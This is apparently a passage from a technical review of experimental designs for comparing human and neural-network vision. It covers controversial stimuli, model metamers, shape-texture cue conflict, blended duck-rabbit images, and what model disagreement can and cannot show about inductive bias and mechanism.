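Part of the correlation probably comes from depth alone, because early-stage metamers are close copies that any system can recognize and late-stage ones often look like noise. But the comparison between standard and adversarially trained networks shows the same relationship at late stages, where depth can't explain it.

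Each person might also have idiosyncratic invariances, which would be as hard to find as any vulnerabilities specific to one person. If so, the networks' failure would be a normal property of recognition systems. Feather and colleagues think this unlikely because several changes to training and architecture substantially reduced these invariances in networks, so a recognition system does not need to have them to the same degree.

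A metamer shows at which stage a model starts to discard information that people use, while a controversial stimulus shows only that the final answers differ. Like the experiments that control neurons, metamers can also expose an error that every available model shares. However, passing the test means little, because a model that copied its input would pass perfectly and explain nothing about recognition. Its only metamer for any image would be the image itself.

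### Shape against texture

Unlike metamers and controversial stimuli, cue-conflict images identify in advance which feature causes a disagreement. Each one combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A model that classifies this image as a cat has relied on shape, and one that classifies it as an elephant has relied on texture. Jaini and colleagues found that people classify such images by shape far more often than a standard ResNet-50 does.

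Geirhos and colleagues introduced the standard set, which has 1,280 images in 16 categories. They made it with style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. Purer stimuli such as sketches were too unlike photographs for ordinary networks to classify well. A model's shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither object do not count.

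*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this score is unreliable. Style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly, and nothing ensures that both are equally visible. In one image, an elephant's texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognizable. When 88 people tried to identify the shapes and textures, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may therefore show a strong preference for shape on these images partly because they can't identify some of the textures.

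The ratio also doesn't show how well a model uses either cue. A model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that identifies 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can rise just because it gets worse at recognizing textures.

The scoring also restricts the answers. ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 classes, but the benchmark considers only a few of them. If a model's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", its answer becomes "cat" when rabbits are left out. Across a range of convolutional networks, the average accuracy was 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all the classes available, and 20% and 30% with restricted classes. Using the formula, these averages give a shape bias of 0.16 with all the classes and 0.40 with restricted classes, although the networks and images are the same.

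Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Human agreement was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. The benchmark scores each cue separately by the rank of the correct label among all of a model's classes. A correct label ranked first scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3, and so on. These scores measure how well a model can use each cue, but they are less direct evidence of which cue it follows when the two conflict.

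Even a reliable cue-conflict test can only examine the features its designers thought of. A search for controversial stimuli can find differences nobody expected, but someone still has to work out what caused them.

### Images that blend two categories

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, compared where people and classifiers draw the line between ducks and rabbits. They used Stable Diffusion to make the pictures. It normally follows a text prompt, which a network called CLIP turns into a list of numbers. Hu and colleagues instead gave it a mixture of two prompts:

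mixture = (1 − α) × "a duck" + α × "a rabbit"

The researchers used five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six settings for how closely the generator followed the mixture. They made ten images for each combination, 300 in total. People chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each image. For each of eight ImageNet classifiers, the researchers separately summed the probabilities of the duck classes and the rabbit classes, then converted the two sums into simulated choices between "duck" and "rabbit".

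They fitted the same curve to both sets of choices:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − α₀)))

The boundary α₀ is the mixture at which "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the answers change there. If α₀ is 0.42, for example, half of the answers are "rabbit" when the rabbit prompt makes up only 42% of the mixture.

People's boundary was close to 0.5, while the classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" earlier and more sharply. Convolutional networks, transformers and a network with a brain-inspired design all behaved much alike. In a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, the classifiers' boundaries were again further from the midpoint than people's, although by less than before.

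The important result is the difference between people and classifiers. People aren't more correct for being closer to the midpoint between the two prompts, because the finished picture at that point may not be halfway between a duck and a rabbit. Part of the difference could come from adding up probabilities, since the totals depend on which ImageNet classes count as ducks and rabbits. The classifiers' boundaries may also be sharper because people get tired and make careless errors. Hu and colleagues do not yet know whether the shift comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated images.

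A search for disagreement between classifiers, like the one that produced the BigGAN mixtures, would probably miss a boundary shift that they all share. The shift towards rabbits also shows that models can agree with one another and still differ from people, although the work on metamers and shared dimensions found that what models share often matches human vision.

### What each design can establish

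| Design | What it holds fixed | What it varies | What the results can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial stimuli | The two models | The stimulus, until the models' predictions conflict | Which model better predicts human responses where the two differ |
| Photographs selected for disagreement | The collection of photographs | The pair of classifiers that determines the selection | Which classifier is right more often on real photographs where the two differ |
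| High- and low-agreement stimuli | The group of models | How similarly the models represent the stimuli | Whether models match brains better where they match one another |
| Model metamers | The activity at one stage of one model | Anything in the stimulus that does not affect that activity | At which stage a model discards information that people use |
| Cue-conflict images | The two competing cues, shape and texture | The objects that supply each cue | Which cue a model or person follows, if both are equally recognizable |
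| Blended-category images | The two categories | The proportion of each in the mixture | Where people and models switch categories, including shifts that all the models share |

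## What disagreement does and does not show about inductive bias

Controversial stimuli show how people and models respond to particular inputs, whereas inductive bias is a property of how they learn. Inferring inductive bias from these responses takes an argument with several steps.

1. Models A and B make incompatible predictions about an image.
2. The human response therefore contradicts at least one of them.
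3. Over many such images, people's responses match model A more often than model B.
4. Model A therefore generalizes to unfamiliar images more as people do than model B does.
5. The procedure that trained model A therefore has an inductive bias closer to the human one.

Step 2 is a matter of logic, and step 3 is an observation. Step 4 assumes that the images fairly represent the cases where the models differ. Step 5 is the hardest to justify, because two models can disagree for reasons other than inductive bias.

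### Four possible outcomes

Suppose model A classifies an image as a 7 and model B classifies it as a 3. If people see a 7, model B is wrong about this image, but model A may still be wrong about others. In the 2022 face study, the inverse-rendering network beat five rivals on two controversial sets, but the test favoured it because it had been trained to recover the parameters used to generate the faces. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 864 people and 12 controversial sets for each of three kinds of face. On front-facing synthetic faces, the inverse-rendering network beat only the two other networks trained on synthetic faces. On photorealistic faces from another generator, StyleGAN3, it did significantly worse than the network trained to identify photographed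 people and the one trained to categorize objects.

If people see a 3, the same reasoning applies with the models' roles reversed. But the set must also include images for which model A's target is the 3 and model B's is the 7. If model A's target were always the 7, and people tended to see 7s in scribbles, people would seem to agree with model A for a reason unrelated to the model. The digit and BigGAN experiments avoided this problem by using every pair of classes in both orders.

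If people see neither model's digit, both models are wrong. Kriegeskorte told the Zuckerman Institute that this outcome reveals a weakness of both models and shows the need for a new one. If people see no digit at all, both models have detected a digit where people don't. If people see a different digit, such as an 8, both models have correctly detected a digit but misplaced the boundaries between digits. Neither result ranks the two models unless people's ratings lean slightly towards one model's digit.

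People's answers to an image may also be split. One person may answer differently on different occasions, which suggests that the image lies close to the human decision boundary. Or different people may each answer consistently but disagree with one another. In both cases, a model that is almost certain of its answer has failed to predict how divided people's answers are. Showing each image twice can distinguish the two cases. Reznik and colleagues repeated 30 images for each person, though mainly to screen out careless participants.

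The third kind of split is between images. People may agree with one another about every image but side with model A on half of them and model B on the other half, as they did with the robust photograph classifiers. Each model then makes its own errors, and neither is clearly closer to people.

### When no controversial stimulus turns up

Two copies of the same network would never disagree, even if they classified images very differently from people. A search for disagreement compares models only with each other, so it can't find an error that all the models share, such as the classifiers' early switch from "duck" to "rabbit" in the blended images.

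A search may also stop too early, or use a generator that can't produce the images on which the models differ. To check whether it stops too early, an experimenter could copy model A, give the copy a known flaw, such as confusing 7s and 3s when the strokes are thick, and run the search on the original and the copy. If the search quickly finds this planted difference but finds none between models A and B, that is stronger evidence that A and B agree, though they could still differ in a way that is harder to find.

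Random sampling gives a firmer result than a search, but only for the source the images are drawn from. If two models agree on all of *n* randomly drawn images, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3/*n* of the images from that source, which is 0.03% when *n* is 10,000. A search gives no such limit, because the images it tries are not a random sample from any source.

Even two models that agreed on every possible image could come from procedures with different inductive biases. In the earlier series 1, 2, 4, a learner that prefers rules that multiply continues with 8, while one that prefers rules that add continues with 7. If both are given 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 instead, the second learner's rule that steps grow by one no longer fits, and both may continue with 32. The extra examples hide the difference in bias. Agreement between two trained models therefore doesn't show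 that their training procedures would behave alike with less data or different data.

### Separating the procedure from the trained network

A trained network depends on three things:

model = *L*(*D*, *s*)

*L* is the learning procedure, including the architecture and training objective. *D* is the training data, and *s* stands for the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights. The inductive bias belongs to *L*, but experimenters compare people's responses with those of the finished model, which also depends on *D* and *s*. To attribute a disagreement to *L*, they have to rule out *D* and *s* as the cause. To attribute it to one part of *L*, such as the objective, they also have to hold the other parts constant.

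Guo and colleagues' 2026 face study contains a good comparison of training objectives, because its inverse-rendering network and one of its autoencoders had the same architecture and learned from the same 3.3 million synthetic faces. The first learned to recover the numbers used to generate a face, and the second learned to compress the image of it. For faces in varied poses, the inverse-rendering network correlated better with human judgments, by 0.07 on random sets and 0.31 on controversial ones. These gaps are on a transformed scale, where correlations of 0.20 and 0.47 are 0.31 apart.

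Training data mattered too. Two autoencoders shared an architecture and an objective, but one was trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces. On front-facing controversial faces, the one trained on photographs matched people better by 0.22, even though the test faces were synthetic. The two networks had the same inductive biases, so disagreement between models does not by itself show that their inductive biases differ.

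Other pairs in the study differ in more than one way. The inverse-rendering network was trained on millions of unrelated faces, while the network that identified synthetic people was trained on 363 pictures of each of 8,631 people, with many added distortions. We therefore can't attribute a gap between those two to the objective alone. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary every choice independently and that they tested only one implementation of each objective. They also used only one architecture, so they don't know whether the same objectives would have similar effects in others, such as a recurrent network.

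### How much the random start matters

*Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer et al., 2020) found that networks differing only in their random starting weights classified images about equally well but developed substantially different internal representations. The digit, small-photograph and BigGAN experiments each used one instance of every model. Model A could therefore win such an experiment because of the starting weights its one instance happened to have.

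More images and more participants don't solve this problem. If two recipes produced equally human-like networks on average, one instance of recipe A would still outscore one instance of recipe B half the time. With three instances of each, there are 20 equally likely possibilities for which three rank highest, so the chance that all three instances of A outscore all three of B is 1 in 20. With five instances of each, the chance that all of A's outscore all of B's falls to 1 in 252.

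Experimenters also need a baseline for how often a search finds controversial images for two instances of the same recipe. Suppose a search succeeds for 80 of the 90 ordered pairs of digits with models A and B. If it also succeeds for 78 with two instances of model A, finding controversial images is almost no evidence of a difference between the recipes. If it succeeds for only five with two instances of model A, most of the disagreement between A and B comes from the recipes. The experiments with digits, small photographs and BigGAN images could not measure this baseline because they had no second instance.

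The face studies come closest, because their search used two instances of each network. In the 2022 simulations, searching with only one instance of each lowered recovery slightly, which suggests that random starts caused only a small part of the disagreement among those six networks. But this result applies to predicted distances between faces from one generator. A pixel search for contradictory labels might exploit differences between instances far more. Both face studies also compared people's judgments with only one reference instance of each network. Repeating that comparison with the other instances would show whether the rankings depend on the choice of instance.

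### Different experience

People's responses also depend on their experience. An MNIST classifier has seen tens of thousands of small digits and perhaps nothing else, whereas an adult has spent decades looking at objects, scenes and text. People also produce digits with hand movements, which Golan and colleagues list as a disadvantage of using digits to study vision in general. If a person and a network respond differently to an unfamiliar scribble, they may have different inductive biases, or similar biases but different experience.

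Researchers face the same ambiguity elsewhere in vision science. People can recognize objects in visual noise that causes ordinary networks to fail. *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision* discusses work by Jang and colleagues, who suspect that people acquire at least part of this ability through experience. Networks they trained on noisy images also performed better in natural weather conditions. Geirhos and colleagues, however, found that training a network on one kind of distortion may not help it with another, even when the two look very similar to people. Exposure therefore seems to explain some of the difference, but people probably also have inductive biases that the networks lack.

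People are also better at following a fairly straight line of separate segments than a sharply curved one. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* considers whether this comes from what people see, since edges in natural images are often fairly straight, with neighbouring segments commonly differing by about 20 degrees in orientation. A network might match people because its designers built in the same preference or because it learned from similar images, and its responses to the test would look the same either way.

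A third example is people's tendency to group objects shaped like animals with animals. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, the network that stood out for showing this tendency had been trained to treat such objects and animals as equivalent, and it showed the same tendency on new examples. Changing what a network learns from can therefore produce a human-like preference, but this doesn't show that people acquire theirs in the same way.

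The 2020 checks with non-digits and ImageNet features gave digit classifiers broader experience, but neither made them respond to controversial images as people do. This counts against the idea that a little more variety would remove the difference, though the added experience was still nothing like a person's. A stricter test would teach people and networks invented categories from the same few examples and then show both controversial images. People would still bring a lifetime of other experience to the task.

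### Why a controversial set is not a benchmark

A model's score on a controversial set depends on the model and on which models it is compared with. Suppose model A gives the same answer as people on 90% of the images where it disagrees with a weak model B, but on only 50% of those where it disagrees with a strong model C. Neither figure estimates how often model A matches people on photographs, or on images in general.

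For this reason, Golan and colleagues used the scores in their 2022 face study only to compare networks. In the 2026 study, Guo and colleagues generated 36 candidate sets for each kind of face, discarded any with unnatural faces, and kept 12 based on how well simulations with each set identified the right network. On front-facing faces, the gap between the best networks and the noise ceiling was wider with these sets than with random ones. The gap shows that all six networks miss something about human judgment, but its size depends partly on the search for faces that would separate the networks.

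Reznik and colleagues offer their images and human judgments as benchmark data for future models. The fair comparison for a new model is with the 17 non-targeted models, whose scores ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, because nobody would have searched for the new model's errors either. If it agreed with people 70% of the time, it would score far above the four targeted models, which scored about 50%, but the searches targeted those four models' errors. To compare the new model with them on equal terms, researchers would have to run new searches that target it and collect new judgments.

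A fixed set of controversial stimuli also becomes less useful once developers train models on it or choose among models by their scores on it. The same is true of ordinary test images, but it matters more here because controversial stimuli are supposed to be cases that a model's training has not prepared it for.

### Forced choices and open ratings

The answers people are allowed to give determine which of the four outcomes an experiment can detect. People in the digit experiment could report seeing no digit, so it could show that both models were wrong. The BigGAN experiment could not show this, because people had to choose one of two labels. Suppose an image barely looks like anything, but looks slightly more like a lion than a race car. Most people would choose "lion" if forced to pick a label, but would rate the probability of a lion at zero if allowed to. A model that is 95% confident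 of a lion would agree with people in the forced choice and disagree with them in the rating.

A forced choice is still the better format for locating a border between two categories, because the result doesn't depend on how cautious people are about reporting that they see something. That caution varies between people and with the instructions. But people also learn from the two labels what to look for, so someone who would never have thought of a race car may find one in an ambiguous shape.

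The scoring restricted the models in the same way, since it ignored the other 998 classes. A non-targeted model whose top-ranked class was jellyfish would still count as having chosen either the lion or the race car.

Chance agreement is also more common with two options. If people's answers had nothing to do with model A's, they would match on about half of the images in a two-way choice, and on about a tenth if people named one of ten digits. Five matches in a row would happen by chance 1 time in 32 with two options and 1 time in 100,000 with ten. A few matches can therefore support a model more strongly when people have many possible answers.

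People arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked, and Guo and colleagues chose to score only the order of the pairs, not the distances between them. A network therefore did not have to match how each person used the scale, but it also got no credit for predicting that one pair looked far more different than all the others.

### Individual people and individual networks

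Researchers can search for a model's errors by having it evaluate thousands of altered images, but they can't do this with a person. In the BigGAN experiment, a session of 203 trials took about 20 minutes, and a single search could use 11,000 images. At that pace, producing one image targeted at a particular person would take about 18 hours of judgments. The person would also get tired, remember earlier images and sometimes give different answers to the same image.

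If people also have hidden vulnerabilities, a network that fails on images designed to exploit its flaws might be no more peculiar than an individual human. The tie among the four robust classifiers on targeted images can't settle this, because there are no human results from an equivalent search. Reznik and colleagues conclude from the fairer comparison, between non-targeted models and individual people, that the 17 additional classifiers would be highly atypical members of the human group.

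Averaging creates another imbalance, because the majority answer of ten people judging an image removes most individual quirks, while a single network keeps all of its own. Golan and colleagues suggest treating each instance of a network as equivalent to one person's brain and comparing the full range of responses across instances with that across people.

Testing whether a training recipe reproduces the differences between people would require a different score from the usual measure of agreement. Suppose eight of ten people see a 7 in an image and two see a 3. One recipe produces ten networks that split in the same way, and another produces ten networks that all answer 7. A randomly chosen network from the first recipe agrees with a randomly chosen person 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while one from the second agrees 80% of the time. The second recipe therefore scores higher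 on the usual measure, although only the first reproduces how people differ. A better score would compare the proportion of networks giving each answer with the proportion of people giving it. Across many images, researchers could also test whether networks from the same recipe disagree about the same images that people disagree about.

### Whether strange images matter for ordinary vision

Even if all the results on controversial images are correct, they may not tell us much about how people recognize a friend or a cup. People's answers to a meaningless pattern may come from guessing or following the instructions. And if two networks differ only on images that nobody sees in daily life, either might be an adequate model of everyday recognition.

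The main argument for using strange images is that a theory of vision should apply to anything people can look at. A network that detects a 3 in static has not learned what a 3 looks like, even if it classifies every real digit correctly, and its accuracy on real digits must depend partly on not being shown static. Golan and colleagues still regard testing on natural images as necessary, and in 2020 no model performed best on both natural and synthetic images.

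A search also does not have to produce strange images. Golan and colleagues note that if two models differed mainly on images like their training data, a suitable search would move towards such images. Experimenters can also restrict the search. For the photorealistic faces, Guo and colleagues added a term that heavily penalized any image in which an automatic detector was unlikely to find a face.

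Their results give some evidence that tests on controversial faces are relevant to ordinary ones. Within each kind of face, synthetic or photorealistic, the networks ranked in much the same order on random and controversial sets, and the gaps between them were mostly larger on the controversial sets. The ranking changed much more between synthetic and photorealistic faces, so for these six networks, the choice of generator affected the ranking more than whether a search had optimized the faces.

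For any strange stimulus, it is useful to check whether people agree about what they see. If they mostly give the same answer, as they did for the BigGAN images, their visual systems are responding in a systematic way that a good model should predict. If their answers are close to random, the image may still show that a confident model is wrong, but it can't show which of two models is closer to human vision.

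### Prediction and mechanism

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) questions whether predicting human responses reveals anything about how human vision works. A network can match people's answers by using features that people ignore, as the network that sorts animals by camera does. The paper argues that researchers who rank networks by predictive success could keep improving the networks' scores without learning how people see. It recommends testing instead whether networks explain the results of controlled psychological experiments, which vary one feature at a time to find out what people rely on.

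Later work has strengthened the objection. In simulations by Avitan and Golan, the network that had generated the judgments was often not the best at predicting them, even with millions of judgments. That network was among the candidates, whereas the human visual system never is. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier study in which Han and colleagues used one network's activity as the data and compared it with the activity of others. A standard measure of similarity ranked the right architecture first when it was among the candidates, but when it was missing, the measure did not distinguish well between convolutional networks and transformers. The best-fitting model may therefore belong to the wrong family, even when the data contain no noise.

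In the face experiments, Guo and colleagues found that the middle layers matched people best on front-facing synthetic faces, while late layers of the two most successful networks matched best on photorealistic faces. Testing only one kind of face would have suggested that a single layer matched people best. Researchers often interpret such a layer as the counterpart of some stage of human vision, but Guo and colleagues conclude that no single layer of these networks corresponds to the representation behind people's judgments.

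Many neuroscientists also want more from an explanation than any comparison of responses can provide. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes the traditional goal as a causal mechanism, often a circuit that computes by having groups of neurons excite and inhibit one another. A classifier that agrees with people about every 7 and 3 would not by itself show that the brain contains a similar circuit.

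*Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, the 2023 reply by Golan, Taylor and colleagues, concedes that psychologists have documented many features of human vision that current networks should explain and don't. But it argues that these failures count against particular networks rather than neural networks in general. A sufficiently large network can implement any computation the brain might perform, so no experiment could refute them all. The reply describes neural networks as a language in which researchers can state hypotheses precisely enough to test. Adversarial examples, model metamers and controversial stimuli are possible because a network has to produce an answer for every image it receives, whereas a verbal theory of how people recognize shapes usually makes no definite prediction about an arbitrary image.

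Golan and colleagues also argue that a good model should account for data from both natural benchmarks and controlled experiments. Large collections of natural images test many aspects of vision at once but may fail to separate rival explanations, while controlled experiments can answer a specific question but may miss what makes vision difficult in realistic conditions. No existing network or other theory accounts for both kinds of data, but they argue that networks are the best available models because the networks recognize objects about as well as people do and predict, imperfectly, which images people will get wrong and how long people will take.

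In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) use the name "neuroconnectionism" for modelling behaviour and brain data with neural networks. They judge the field by whether its failures lead to better models, a standard they take from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. For example, the discovery that networks relied on texture led to training methods that make them rely more on shape, and adversarial examples led to robust models.

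The reply is convincing about refutation, but if networks can express any mechanism, we can't infer which mechanism people use from the fact that some network predicts human responses well. Kriegeskorte, who co-wrote the reply, had called this flexibility a peril in the abstract of a 2021 talk, because it makes rival models hard to tell apart. All the evidence about mechanism then has to come from comparing specific networks, and the stimuli and controls limit how much each comparison can show.

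Controversial stimuli answer part of the objection. A network that sorts animals by the type of camera used to photograph them and one that sorts them by shape will disagree about a pet photographed with a professional camera, and people's answers will count against the one that relies on the camera. Prediction can therefore separate two mechanisms whenever researchers can find a stimulus to which they respond differently. If the mechanisms respond identically to every stimulus, researchers need evidence from inside the brain. The digit and BigGAN experiments also avoided the fitting that caused many of the errors in Avitan and Golan's simulations, because they compared the models' own outputs with people's answers.

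If the experiments that vary one factor at a time show that networks trained for one objective consistently match people better than otherwise identical networks, that objective may help explain why human vision represents faces or objects as it does. The result would not show how neurons carry out the computation, which is what many neuroscientists want to know. Bowers and colleagues' objection still applies to anyone who treats the best-matching network as a description of the brain's circuitry, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that training for that objective makes a network respond more like people.
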